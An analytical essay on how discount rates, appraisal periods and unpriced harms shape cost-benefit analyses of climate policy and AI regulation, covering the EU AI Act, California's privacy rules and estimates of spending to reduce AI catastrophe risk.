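Cutting emissions could plausibly bring larger benefits either when people turn out rich or when they turn out poor. If technology improves faster than expected, people produce more, emit more and suffer more damage from each extra ton. The benefits of cutting emissions then come mostly in rich futures, so their beta is positive. If the climate instead proves more sensitive than expected, warming makes people poorer just when emission cuts are most valuable, so beta is negative.

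*The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2017) starts with a simple model to show how much beta depends on the source of uncertainty. In the model, damage rises with the square of warming and in proportion to output. If only growth is uncertain, beta is about 2. If only the climate's response is uncertain and damage is around 5% of output, beta is about −19. Earlier economists who found a negative beta had left out uncertainty about growth. Nordhaus included it in a 2011 study and found that the hottest futures tended to be richer.

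To combine them, Dietz and colleagues ran a modified version of DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs, including productivity, population, climate sensitivity and the severity of damage. They removed a billion tons of emissions in 2015 and measured how the later benefits moved with consumption. Beta was between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. It then fell to about 0.5 by 2230 under business as usual, but stayed near 1 if governments made deep cuts in emissions.

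Temporary productivity shocks drove the result, and alone gave a beta just above 1. The runs also allowed for extreme warming and steeply rising damage, which lowered beta but not below zero. The assumption that damage grows in proportion to output helps keep beta positive, but the direct evidence for it came from a single earlier study.

A beta near 1 rules out treating emission cuts as insurance with a negative risk premium. The amount it adds to the discount rate is much less clear. American share returns imply a premium of about five percentage points, while fluctuations in consumption in the model imply only 0.2. Dietz and colleagues lean towards the figure from share returns.

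They also argue that a higher beta raises the social cost of carbon, despite the higher discount rate, because expected damage is larger if damage grows with the economy. They use American figures of 2% for growth, 4% for its yearly volatility and 2 for μ. With these figures, moving beta from 0 to 1 adds about 2.1 percentage points to the yearly growth of the expected benefit and only 0.3 points to the discount rate. The present value of a benefit a century away rises nearly sixfold.

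This conclusion depends on a small premium. It holds when Dietz and colleagues raise μ to 10 to allow for high share returns, but that implies a premium of only 1.6 points. With the five-point premium they take from the market, the higher discount rate outweighs the extra growth, and the same present value falls by about 95%. An analyst therefore can't tell from a positive beta alone whether prevention is worth more or less.

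### The dismal theorem

An average over 50,000 runs can still miss the outcomes that matter most. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the very worst outcomes could outweigh any discount rate, a result he called the dismal theorem.

1. With a μ of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its old level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.
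2. If economists knew how widely future growth could vary, and it followed a bell curve, the chance of an extreme loss would shrink very fast. The average value of a future dollar would then be finite.
3. But they have to estimate that spread from limited evidence, and it may be wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the chance of an extreme loss shrinks much more slowly. More evidence makes the tail thinner without removing it.
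4. Far enough into the tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the chance of needing it falls. The average has no upper limit, so people should be willing to give up almost anything now for a dollar that is certain to arrive later.

In a simplified example, there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. If each tenfold fall makes a dollar 100 times as valuable, the first disaster adds 1% × 100 = 1 to the average value of a future dollar. The second adds 0.1% × 10,000 = 10, the third adds 100, and the total grows without limit.

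Discounting cannot prevent this, because it shrinks every term by the same factor. Raising δ from Stern's 0.1% to Nordhaus's 3% divides each term by about 300 over two centuries, but going three steps further into the tail more than offsets that reduction.

Weitzman did not think society should pay an infinite amount, so he set a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies. He tied the floor to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. In the simplified example, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% alone raises the total from 11 to 111. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows.

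Weitzman estimated the risk of extreme warming by averaging 22 studies and adding a rough allowance for gases that warming could release from thawing soils. He assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates extremely crude. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely bring between 2°C and 5°C of warming. This suggests that Weitzman's probabilities of extreme warming were too high, though the panel's range leaves out some of the slow releases he worried about.

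### What the theorem needs

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under strong conditions, which he details in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). An extra dollar must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in a hundred billion billion. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

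The tail must also be very fat. If each further tenfold fall in the example were 1,000 times less likely, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 1.1. Nordhaus looked at two databases of past collapses in consumption and found tails too thin for the theorem to apply.

His most useful point for regulators is that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. If an asteroid is too big to deflect, the size of the disaster is no reason to spend money trying. An analyst valuing an AI safety rule likewise needs to estimate how much of the danger the rule removes, however large the potential loss.

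Weitzman (2009), *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this critique. Weitzman is concerned less about infinity than about how much the standard models depend on untested assumptions. Economists fit a formula to the damage from mild warming and then extend it to extreme warming, largely because the formula is familiar. Even without uncertainty, changing how damage combines with consumption can justify much deeper emission cuts. Weitzman adds that if Nordhaus rejects the usual welfare function because it gives extreme results, he is rejecting the one he uses in his own models.

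Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman on infinite losses. But his historical evidence is weak for a danger without precedent, because records of past collapses come from societies that survived them. He also accepts that extreme outcomes can change the best policy without making the expected loss infinite. His test is to repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer events and see whether the best policy stops changing. An analyst of AI risk could run that test without accepting Weitzman's dismal theorem, and would learn more from it than from trying another discount rate.

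### Leaving the damage out

American agencies have since mostly stopped assigning a money value to a ton of emissions. In January 2025, Executive Order 14154 disbanded the group that had set the official values and withdrew its estimates. In May, OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025), told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and expected cases that need a money value to be "few to none." He said that even agencies required by a court ruling to quantify emissions should not assign them a money value. The guidance revoked the $190 value, according to Chemnick (2025) in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

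Clark gave uncertainty as the reason. He listed eight sources of it, including future population, economic growth and the discount rate, and argued that a money figure would mislead the public. The uncertainty is real, as the range from $1 to $190 shows. But leaving the damage out of the total has the same effect as counting it as zero, which is lower than even the first Trump administration's estimates. Weitzman drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty, arguing that a risk-averse society should worry more when the probability of disaster is less clear.

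Suppose repealing a rule would save companies $100 million and add a million tons of carbon dioxide. The repeal passes a cost-benefit test if carbon dioxide is valued at $51 a ton, but fails at $190. If the emissions are assigned no cost, the repeal passes even if it adds 100 million tons. Even a 7% discount rate reduces the estimated harm less than assigning it no cost does, because it preserves most of the value of harm that occurs within a few years.

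The agency could instead report a break-even value, as the 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows. It could state that this repeal is worthwhile only if a ton of emissions does less than $100 of damage. The agency would not need an official price to say this, and readers could see what they would have to believe about the damage to support the repeal.

The EPA applied the new approach within weeks. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the agency's analysis of the proposed repeal of carbon limits on power plants put no dollar value on the extra climate damage. The government projected a net gain from the repeal, but modelling described in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* found that its costs could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion, not counting damage from dirtier air.

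In January 2026 the EPA extended the practice to health. It stopped putting money values on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier methods had given the public "false precision and confidence," according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It still counted companies' compliance costs in dollars. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that this makes the comparison lopsided. It also shows that omission can spread from a poorly understood harm to harms that agencies have priced for decades.

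The Office of Management and Budget's list of memoranda up to June 2026 shows no guidance on carbon later than Clark's, which the EPA's latest work seems to follow. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October, covers proposed changes to emission rules for oil and gas wells. It gives the projected gain in "monetized economic surplus" for 2027 to 2050 in dollars, discounted to 2025. It lists the emission increases in a separate table and discusses the effects of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, outside the chapter on economic surplus.

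This arrangement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dollar total leaves out climate damage. If it does, a lower discount rate would make the repeal look better, because it would raise the value of future savings without counting the climate damage.

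## What impact analyses of AI rules have counted and discounted

Officials who assess AI rules count what companies will spend to comply, and sometimes an ordinary harm such as cybercrime. They have mostly not put a monetary value on catastrophic harm, so their analyses have had no catastrophic loss to discount. American agencies did put a monetary value on the distant harm from carbon emissions, but withdrew it.

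The European Commission estimated the costs of the EU's AI Act in 2021, when it proposed the law. The California Privacy Protection Agency assessed rules on data security and automated decisions in 2024, and again in 2025 after narrowing them.

| | EU AI Act, 2021 | California draft, 2024 | California final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2025 only | 2027 to 2036 | 2028 to 2037 |
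| Discount rate | None in the cost estimates | Federal funds rate, for effects on the wider economy | None given |
| Costs | €200 million to €600 million | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits in money | None for safety | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Value of preventing a catastrophe | None | None | None |

### One year of costs for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares several ways to regulate AI, from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for every system. The Commission chose compulsory requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

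The Commission estimated the cost by multiplying the hours each requirement would take by an average wage. For a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, meeting the data requirements would cost €2,763, documentation €4,390 and information for users €3,627, for a total of just under €11,000. Companies would do about a third of this work anyway, so the Commission cut the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000. It called this 4–5% of the development cost, although €7,000 is only about 4% of €170,000.

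The Commission then applied its percentage to the €65 billion that might be invested in AI in the EU in 2025, which gave about €3 billion. Because it expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, it reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million, and added about €100 million for outside inspections. The estimate covers only one year, so there was nothing to discount.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same research to estimate a much higher cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this figure covered every AI system and did not account for what companies already do.

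By the Commission's own figures, adding the costs of robustness and human oversight brings the total for a system to €29,277, or 17% of its development cost. Applying 17% to the highest forecast of EU investment from 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion, gives a cost of €31 billion. Under the Commission's assumptions, compliance over the same five years would cost between €0.4 billion and €1.4 billion. The choice of which systems and tasks to count therefore changes the estimate more than twentyfold, while raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% would change it by about 13%.

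The Commission expected fewer deaths and injuries and less property damage, but it did not estimate the size of these reductions. It ranked the options mainly by how many risky systems each would cover. A footnote cites an estimate by the European Parliament's researchers that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. That figure is the gain from having one set of rules instead of many national ones, and it does not include any benefit from preventing accidents.

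Some of the Commission's reasoning doesn't depend on monetary values. The Commission imagines recruitment software that is profitable only if it can discriminate against women, and accepts that the law would force it off the market. Discounting can't settle this choice, because the Commission considers equal treatment a right.

According to the UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, most attempts to assess AI regulation concentrate on compliance costs. Assessments of the AI Act are fairly typical. Compliance costs are a sensible place to start, but they leave out effects on prices, small firms and public trust, as well as the harms the rules might prevent.

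Leaving catastrophe out of an impact analysis is not always an oversight. A rule about recruitment software probably does nothing to prevent human extinction, so its benefit on that count is close to zero. The omission is harder to justify for the Act's duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk." Legislators added these after the Commission's 2021 estimate, which therefore does not cover them.

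### California's early costs and late benefits

California's analysis is much fuller. The draft rules required businesses that handle a lot of personal data to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of some uses of that data. The rules also let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. Up to 52,326 businesses would have had to comply.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) gives yearly figures for the first four years, in billions of dollars.

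| Year | Costs | Benefits | Net benefit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 2029 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

The rules pass a cost-benefit test if the analysis covers three years, but not two. The discount rate matters much less. Discounted to 2027, the four-year net benefit is $5.6 billion at 3% and $4.9 billion at 7%, and the rate would have to reach about 90% to reduce it to zero.

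Most of the benefits come later still. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the full study behind the summary, put them at $66.3 billion in 2036 alone. If benefits grow at a steady 53% a year between 2030 and 2036, they add up to $188 billion over the decade, very close to the official total of $186 billion. Spreading the remaining costs evenly over those six years gives a ten-year net benefit of:

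- $178 billion with no discounting
- $143 billion at 3%
- $108 billion at 7%

Without discounting, leaving out 2036 gives $113 billion. Ending the analysis one year early therefore reduces the result almost as much as applying a 7% discount rate.

Behnke and colleagues did discount the effects on California's wider economy, but they oddly used the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other overnight, to measure how people value the future. The Federal Reserve adjusts this rate to control inflation, so it is a poor guide to what a benefit in 2036 is worth. The rate also includes inflation, whereas their model uses constant prices. In August 2024 the rate was above 5%, and about half of that only made up for rising prices.

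The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the study and broadly accepted its method. In its letter, the department asked why investment across the state would first fall by 5.5% and then end the decade nearly 36% higher, and why the state's economy would grow so much faster than its tax revenue. The letter doesn't mention the discount rate, but the answers to these questions could change the result far more than the rate could.

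### The cybercrime forecast

All of the money benefits come from preventing seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware and identity theft. Behnke and colleagues started with the losses that Californians report to the FBI, which they expected to reach $2.4 billion in 2027. They multiplied this by five, because only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, had reported the crime. Then they assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses:

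$2.4 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $1.5 billion

The 12.6% figure comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches at organisations that broke many security rules cost that much more than the average breach. This is weak evidence for what an audit would achieve, because careless organisations may differ from careful ones in many other ways.

The forecast for later years is harder to believe. Reported losses rise to $105.2 billion in 2036, which implies total losses of $526 billion in California from these seven crimes. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the current cost of all cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

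A critique on the website of CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, partly blames an arithmetical error for the inflated losses. The error is probably in the growth formula. Behnke and colleagues divided the total percentage growth in losses since 2016 by the number of years. If losses rise from $1 million to $4.5 million in seven years, this method gives 50% a year, but because growth compounds, the actual rate is only 24%. The official benefits rise by about half every year, which suggests that the forecast compounds the larger rate. Over nine years, 50% growth multiplies losses by 38, and 24% growth multiplies them by about seven.

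As a rough correction, suppose losses grow by 24% a year from 2023 onwards. The ten-year benefits then drop from $186 billion to about $22 billion, still more than twice the costs. Now suppose the audits also work only half as well as the study assumes. In that case the discount rate finally matters:

| Discount rate | Benefits | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $9.2 billion | $8.9 billion | Passes |
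| 7% | $7.4 billion | $8.1 billion | Fails |

The official forecast was so large that no reasonable rate could have changed the verdict.

### Weaker rules with larger benefits

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency cut back its rules, a change that would save businesses $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the revisions, which include deleting the definition of "artificial intelligence" and removing generative models and deepfakes from the activities that require a risk assessment. The estimated ten-year compliance cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and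 Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form for the final rules, estimates the benefits at $282 billion, up from $186 billion, even though less regulation would normally prevent less crime.

The change in dates can explain nearly all of the increase. The draft covered the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and the final rules cover 2028 to 2037. This shift removes a small benefit at the start and adds a much larger one at the end. If the draft's benefits had kept growing at 53%, they would have reached $102 billion in 2037, and the total for the later window would have been about $286 billion. In the official estimate for the final rules, 2037 alone accounts for $111 billion, or 39% of the benefits.

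The form also lists an alternative with benefits of $186 billion, the same as the draft's total for the earlier window. The agency may therefore have compared its final rules with alternatives measured over a different period.

### What a ten-year limit does

An analysis with a ten-year appraisal period includes the discounted value of a harm prevented in year ten but excludes the same harm prevented in year eleven. With discounting alone, a harm in year eleven would still count for 48% of its value at a 7% rate and 72% at 3%. The ten-year limit therefore has the same effect as applying an infinite discount rate to everything after year ten.

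The ten-year limit also makes the choice among ordinary discount rates matter much less, so advocates of AI safety gain little from a lower rate if the limit stays. A rule that prevents $100 million of expected harm every year has ten-year benefits of $702 million at 7% and $898 million at 2%, a difference of 28%. With no time limit, the benefits are $1.4 billion at 7% and $5 billion at 2%.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, counts a rule's costs and benefits over ten years by default. It commissioned *Discount rates and appraisal periods for the cost–benefit analysis* (2026) from Oxera, an economics consultancy, partly to find out whether it should keep that default. Oxera saw a good case for a fixed period, because nobody can say how long a financial rule will stay relevant, whereas a bridge has a known useful life. A standard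 period also makes rules easier to compare and saves officials from having to justify a new period each time.

Officials already use longer periods for some policies. British appraisals of roads and railways cover 60 years, and health officials have used 25 years for measures against obesity, because the illnesses it causes tend to come later in life. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind British rules, accepts ten years when costs and benefits are spread fairly evenly over time, and allows a longer period when benefits take many years to appear.

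The American guidance of 2023, since revoked, had a stricter test. According to Oxera, agencies were not to end the analysis period at a point where later effects could turn a net cost into a net benefit, or shorten it to leave out effects that were hard to estimate.

An AI safety rule could easily fail that test. For example, a rule might require companies to spend £1 billion once on secure data centres that prevent £100 million of expected harm each year. Over ten years, at a 3% discount rate, the benefits are worth £853 million, so the rule fails. The benefits match the cost early in the thirteenth year, and over 30 years they are worth almost £2 billion.

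The ten-year limit can also leave out most of the damage from a disaster that happens within the ten years. If an attack in year eight would reduce output by £100 billion a year for three decades, a ten-year analysis counts only the first three years of losses. A reader could reasonably think officials had counted all the damage from the attack.

There is a serious argument for assessing AI rules over short periods, because a rule for today's models may be useless in ten years. The FCA once used five years for a market data service because the first contract lasted five years and the FCA could not make realistic estimates beyond that. But an analyst can allow for obsolescence without ignoring all benefits after a fixed year. If a rule has a 10% chance of becoming useless each year, it has a 31% chance of still working after eleven years, so the analyst should count 31% of that year's benefit.

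Transport officials often add a residual value at the end of an appraisal to represent what a road or bridge will still be worth. Analysts assessing an AI rule could likewise add a value for the protection it is likely to provide after year ten, and show that number separately so that readers can reject it if they find it too speculative.

### AI measures that need no such analysis

California requires this kind of assessment for agency regulations with an economic impact above $50 million. The requirement doesn't apply to legislation, such as SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, or its successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also statutes rather than agency regulations.

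The federal requirement for cost-benefit analysis applies to agency rules, so it did not cover the president's 2026 executive order on access to AI models or his voluntary accord with AI companies. Somebody may still have estimated what these measures would cost or prevent, but the usual procedures for regulations did not require it. If agencies later write detailed regulations under the statutes, the requirement could apply again.

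### Whether to put a number on catastrophe

To include a catastrophe in a cost-benefit analysis, an official has to estimate how much a rule reduces its probability. For a rule that costs €600 million a year and a catastrophe that would cost €100 trillion, the result depends on very small changes in probability. If the rule cuts the yearly risk by one in a million, its annual benefit is €100 million, which is less than its cost. If it cuts the risk by one in 100,000, the benefit is €1 billion, which exceeds the cost. Officials have no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check either estimate.

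This is the best reason to leave the number out. California's $282 billion figure looks official but rests on a chain of weak assumptions, even though it concerns crimes that the FBI records every year. A figure for extinction would have far less evidence behind it. Officials who wanted to justify a rule could pick a higher probability, and opponents could reply with their own speculative numbers, such as an estimate of the lives that AI would have saved if the rule had not delayed a new medicine.

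But leaving a benefit unquantified can tilt the result, as it does with carbon. California considered a stricter version of its draft rules that would have cost 83% more in the first year. The agency had too little information to estimate the extra benefits, and it rejected the stricter version as no more effective. It may have been right, but with only the extra costs estimated, its analysis could not have favored the stricter version.

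The same thing may have happened to the rules on automated decisions. They would have cost businesses $835 million in the first year, and the agency put no dollar value on their benefits, which included less discrimination. When it narrowed the package, it cut the cost of these rules by 83%, a larger percentage than for the package as a whole. But the agency was also responding to public comments and to doubts about whether parts of the draft were constitutional, so the cut doesn't prove that anyone treated the unpriced benefits as worth nothing.

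Some severe harms from AI are easier to estimate than extinction. If AI made cybercrime 20% worse, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year, according to GovAI's figures. An official could include that possibility in an impact analysis using existing cybercrime records, without taking a position on extinction.

Some lawyers think governments should act on the risk of extinction even without a probability for it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not put off preventing serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They accept that most of the experts who warn of extinction don't consider it likely, but argue that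 nobody can rule it out and that existing laws don't deal with it. They note that even the EU's AI Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, although it requires a way to shut down some systems safely.

Druzin and colleagues give a good answer to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but their principle is less helpful to an official deciding how much to do. It would support both a rule costing €600 million a year and one costing €60 billion, and it provides no way to weigh a small chance of extinction against the certain loss of some useful technology. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

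Analysts could avoid both inventing a probability and leaving a blank by calculating a break-even figure, which American guidance already allows. The Commission's highest estimate of the AI Act's cost was €600 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, the Act would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000, even with no other benefits. If each year's spending reduced only the chance of a catastrophe 30 years later, the cut would have to be 0.015 percentage points at a 3% discount rate and 0.046 at 7%.

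## Estimates of how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophe

Officials have mostly left catastrophe out of their analyses of AI rules, but a few academics have used agencies' road safety methods to estimate the value of preventing it. Two of these estimates count mainly the benefits to people alive today, and both support large spending. The discount rate affects them only modestly because both place the danger within ten or twenty years. The results depend much more on the probability of disaster and how much spending can reduce it, and there is little evidence for either.

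### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should fund a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They are writing partly for longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, but they argue that the case for the programme holds even without counting benefits to future people.

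Shulman and Thornley put the total cost at $319.6 billion. Pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years, cost $176.4 billion. A network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater costs $122.4 billion, and stronger enforcement of the treaty against biological weapons costs $0.8 billion. Nuclear measures and AI safety get up to $10 billion each. They then round the total up to $400 billion.

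They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

1. The programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
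4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting for ten years at 7%, the highest official rate, means dividing by 1.07^10, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme's benefits exceed its costs by $246 billion, even though the calculation assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit comes at the end. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if only they counted.

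The benefit would rise to $945 billion at a 3% discount rate and $1.04 trillion at 2%. The programme passes a cost-benefit test at any rate below about 12%, because an ordinary rate doesn't remove most of the value over ten years.

The discount rate would matter more if the catastrophe were further away. With everything else unchanged, the programme passes the cost-benefit test at 7% only if the catastrophe it prevents would come within about 17 years. The limit is 39 years at 3% and 58 years at 2%.

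### The 1-in-1,000 assumption

Shulman and Thornley defend the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk by asking readers to picture an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment makes the assumption easier to understand but doesn't provide evidence for it.

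The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of disaster over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Cutting the risk per decade by 0.1 percentage points would therefore remove only about a twentieth of it. That seems achievable to anyone who accepts Ord's estimates, but his AI estimate is the largest of the three and the most speculative.

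Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, the higher value of life by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by less than 1.5.

Only about 3% of the programme's cost is for AI, so the result is not an estimate of how much to spend on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth funding just to prevent another Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. Past pandemics give some idea of how often to expect one, but there is no similar record for AI disasters.

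### What the next dollar buys

Another objection is that the calculation gives only an average. A government can fund part of the programme, so it needs to know what each part adds.

Suppose the most effective $100 billion of a $400 billion programme achieves 80% of the reduction in risk. That spending produces $517 billion in benefits, while the remaining $300 billion produces only $129 billion. The programme's total benefits exceed its cost, but the government should fund only the first $100 billion. Lowering the discount rate to 2% would raise the benefits of the remaining spending to $208 billion, still less than its cost.

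Shulman and Thornley answer that they deliberately chose cautious assumptions. With more reasonable ones, they think each measure would plausibly pass a cost-benefit test on its own. In the example, a 0.5-point cut in risk would make the last $300 billion worth $646 billion, even at a 7% discount rate. Their reply therefore works if the larger cut is realistic, but the 0.5-point figure is their own judgment.

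The calculation also depends on the population of the country that pays. A country with a fifth of America's population would get benefits of $129 billion from the same programme, even if it valued each life as highly, so it would not pay $400 billion for it alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. This makes economic sense because every country benefits, but each government would be tempted to let the others pay.

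### From Covid-19 to AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone and reaches a much larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks whether similar spending would be worthwhile.

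He is cautious about the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 people could also see that the virus was killing their neighbours and had good reason to think that staying at home would help, whereas the danger from AI and the remedies for it are both uncertain.

Jones also makes a simple estimate using the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 20 years away, each person could spend about $5,000 a year to remove it. But this assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

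His model drops that assumption. A typical American divides each year's income between consumption and AI safety for ten years. Then AI either kills everyone or leaves them to live out their lives. Safety spending raises the chance of survival but leaves less to consume, so it should continue until the next dollar would be worth more as consumption. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, discounted and measured in years of consumption.

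A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. If δ is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model needs a more detailed assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any safety spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones explains in a set of slides that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, because each year's GDP removes half of the risk that spending can still remove.

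The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States today, that is roughly $4.9 trillion a year. It is hard to imagine safety research absorbing so much money, although a deliberate slowdown in AI could easily cost that much.

### What changes Jones's answer

The table shows the best yearly spending when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline values. The rows for discount rates are calculated from Jones's formula.

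| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
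| Discount rate of 0% instead of 1% | 16.9% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 13.7% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 9.6% |

Jones discounts at 1% a year. Changing this rate changes only how heavily Jones discounts for the time until the danger. In principle the rate could also affect the value of the years that survivors would go on to live, but Jones derives that value from the $10 million per life that agencies use, which already reflects how people weigh their own futures.

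Raising the rate to 7% has about the same effect as halving the risk, because ten years of discounting at 7% cuts a benefit by about half. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two, so this change matters less than it would if they roughly agreed.

The discount rate matters more if the danger is 20 years away. The optimal amount to spend then falls from 10.2% of GDP at a 1% rate to 3.0% at a 7% rate.

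In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is zero if the extinction risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar of safety spending is then worth less than a dollar of consumption. At a 7% discount rate, this threshold rises to about 0.42%. The discount rate can therefore affect whether any spending is worthwhile when the risk is close to the threshold, but not when it is 5% or 0.01%.

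Jones ran 10 million simulations to allow for uncertainty. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the risk arrives from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how well spending works, from not at all to almost perfectly. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

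These percentages show how often spending is worthwhile if every value in each range is equally likely. That is an assumption, so they are not the probabilities that spending is worthwhile. When Jones let the risk go up to 10%, the average best amount to spend rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of cases where the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%. Someone who thought the risk was almost certainly below 0.1% would get zero in most cases.

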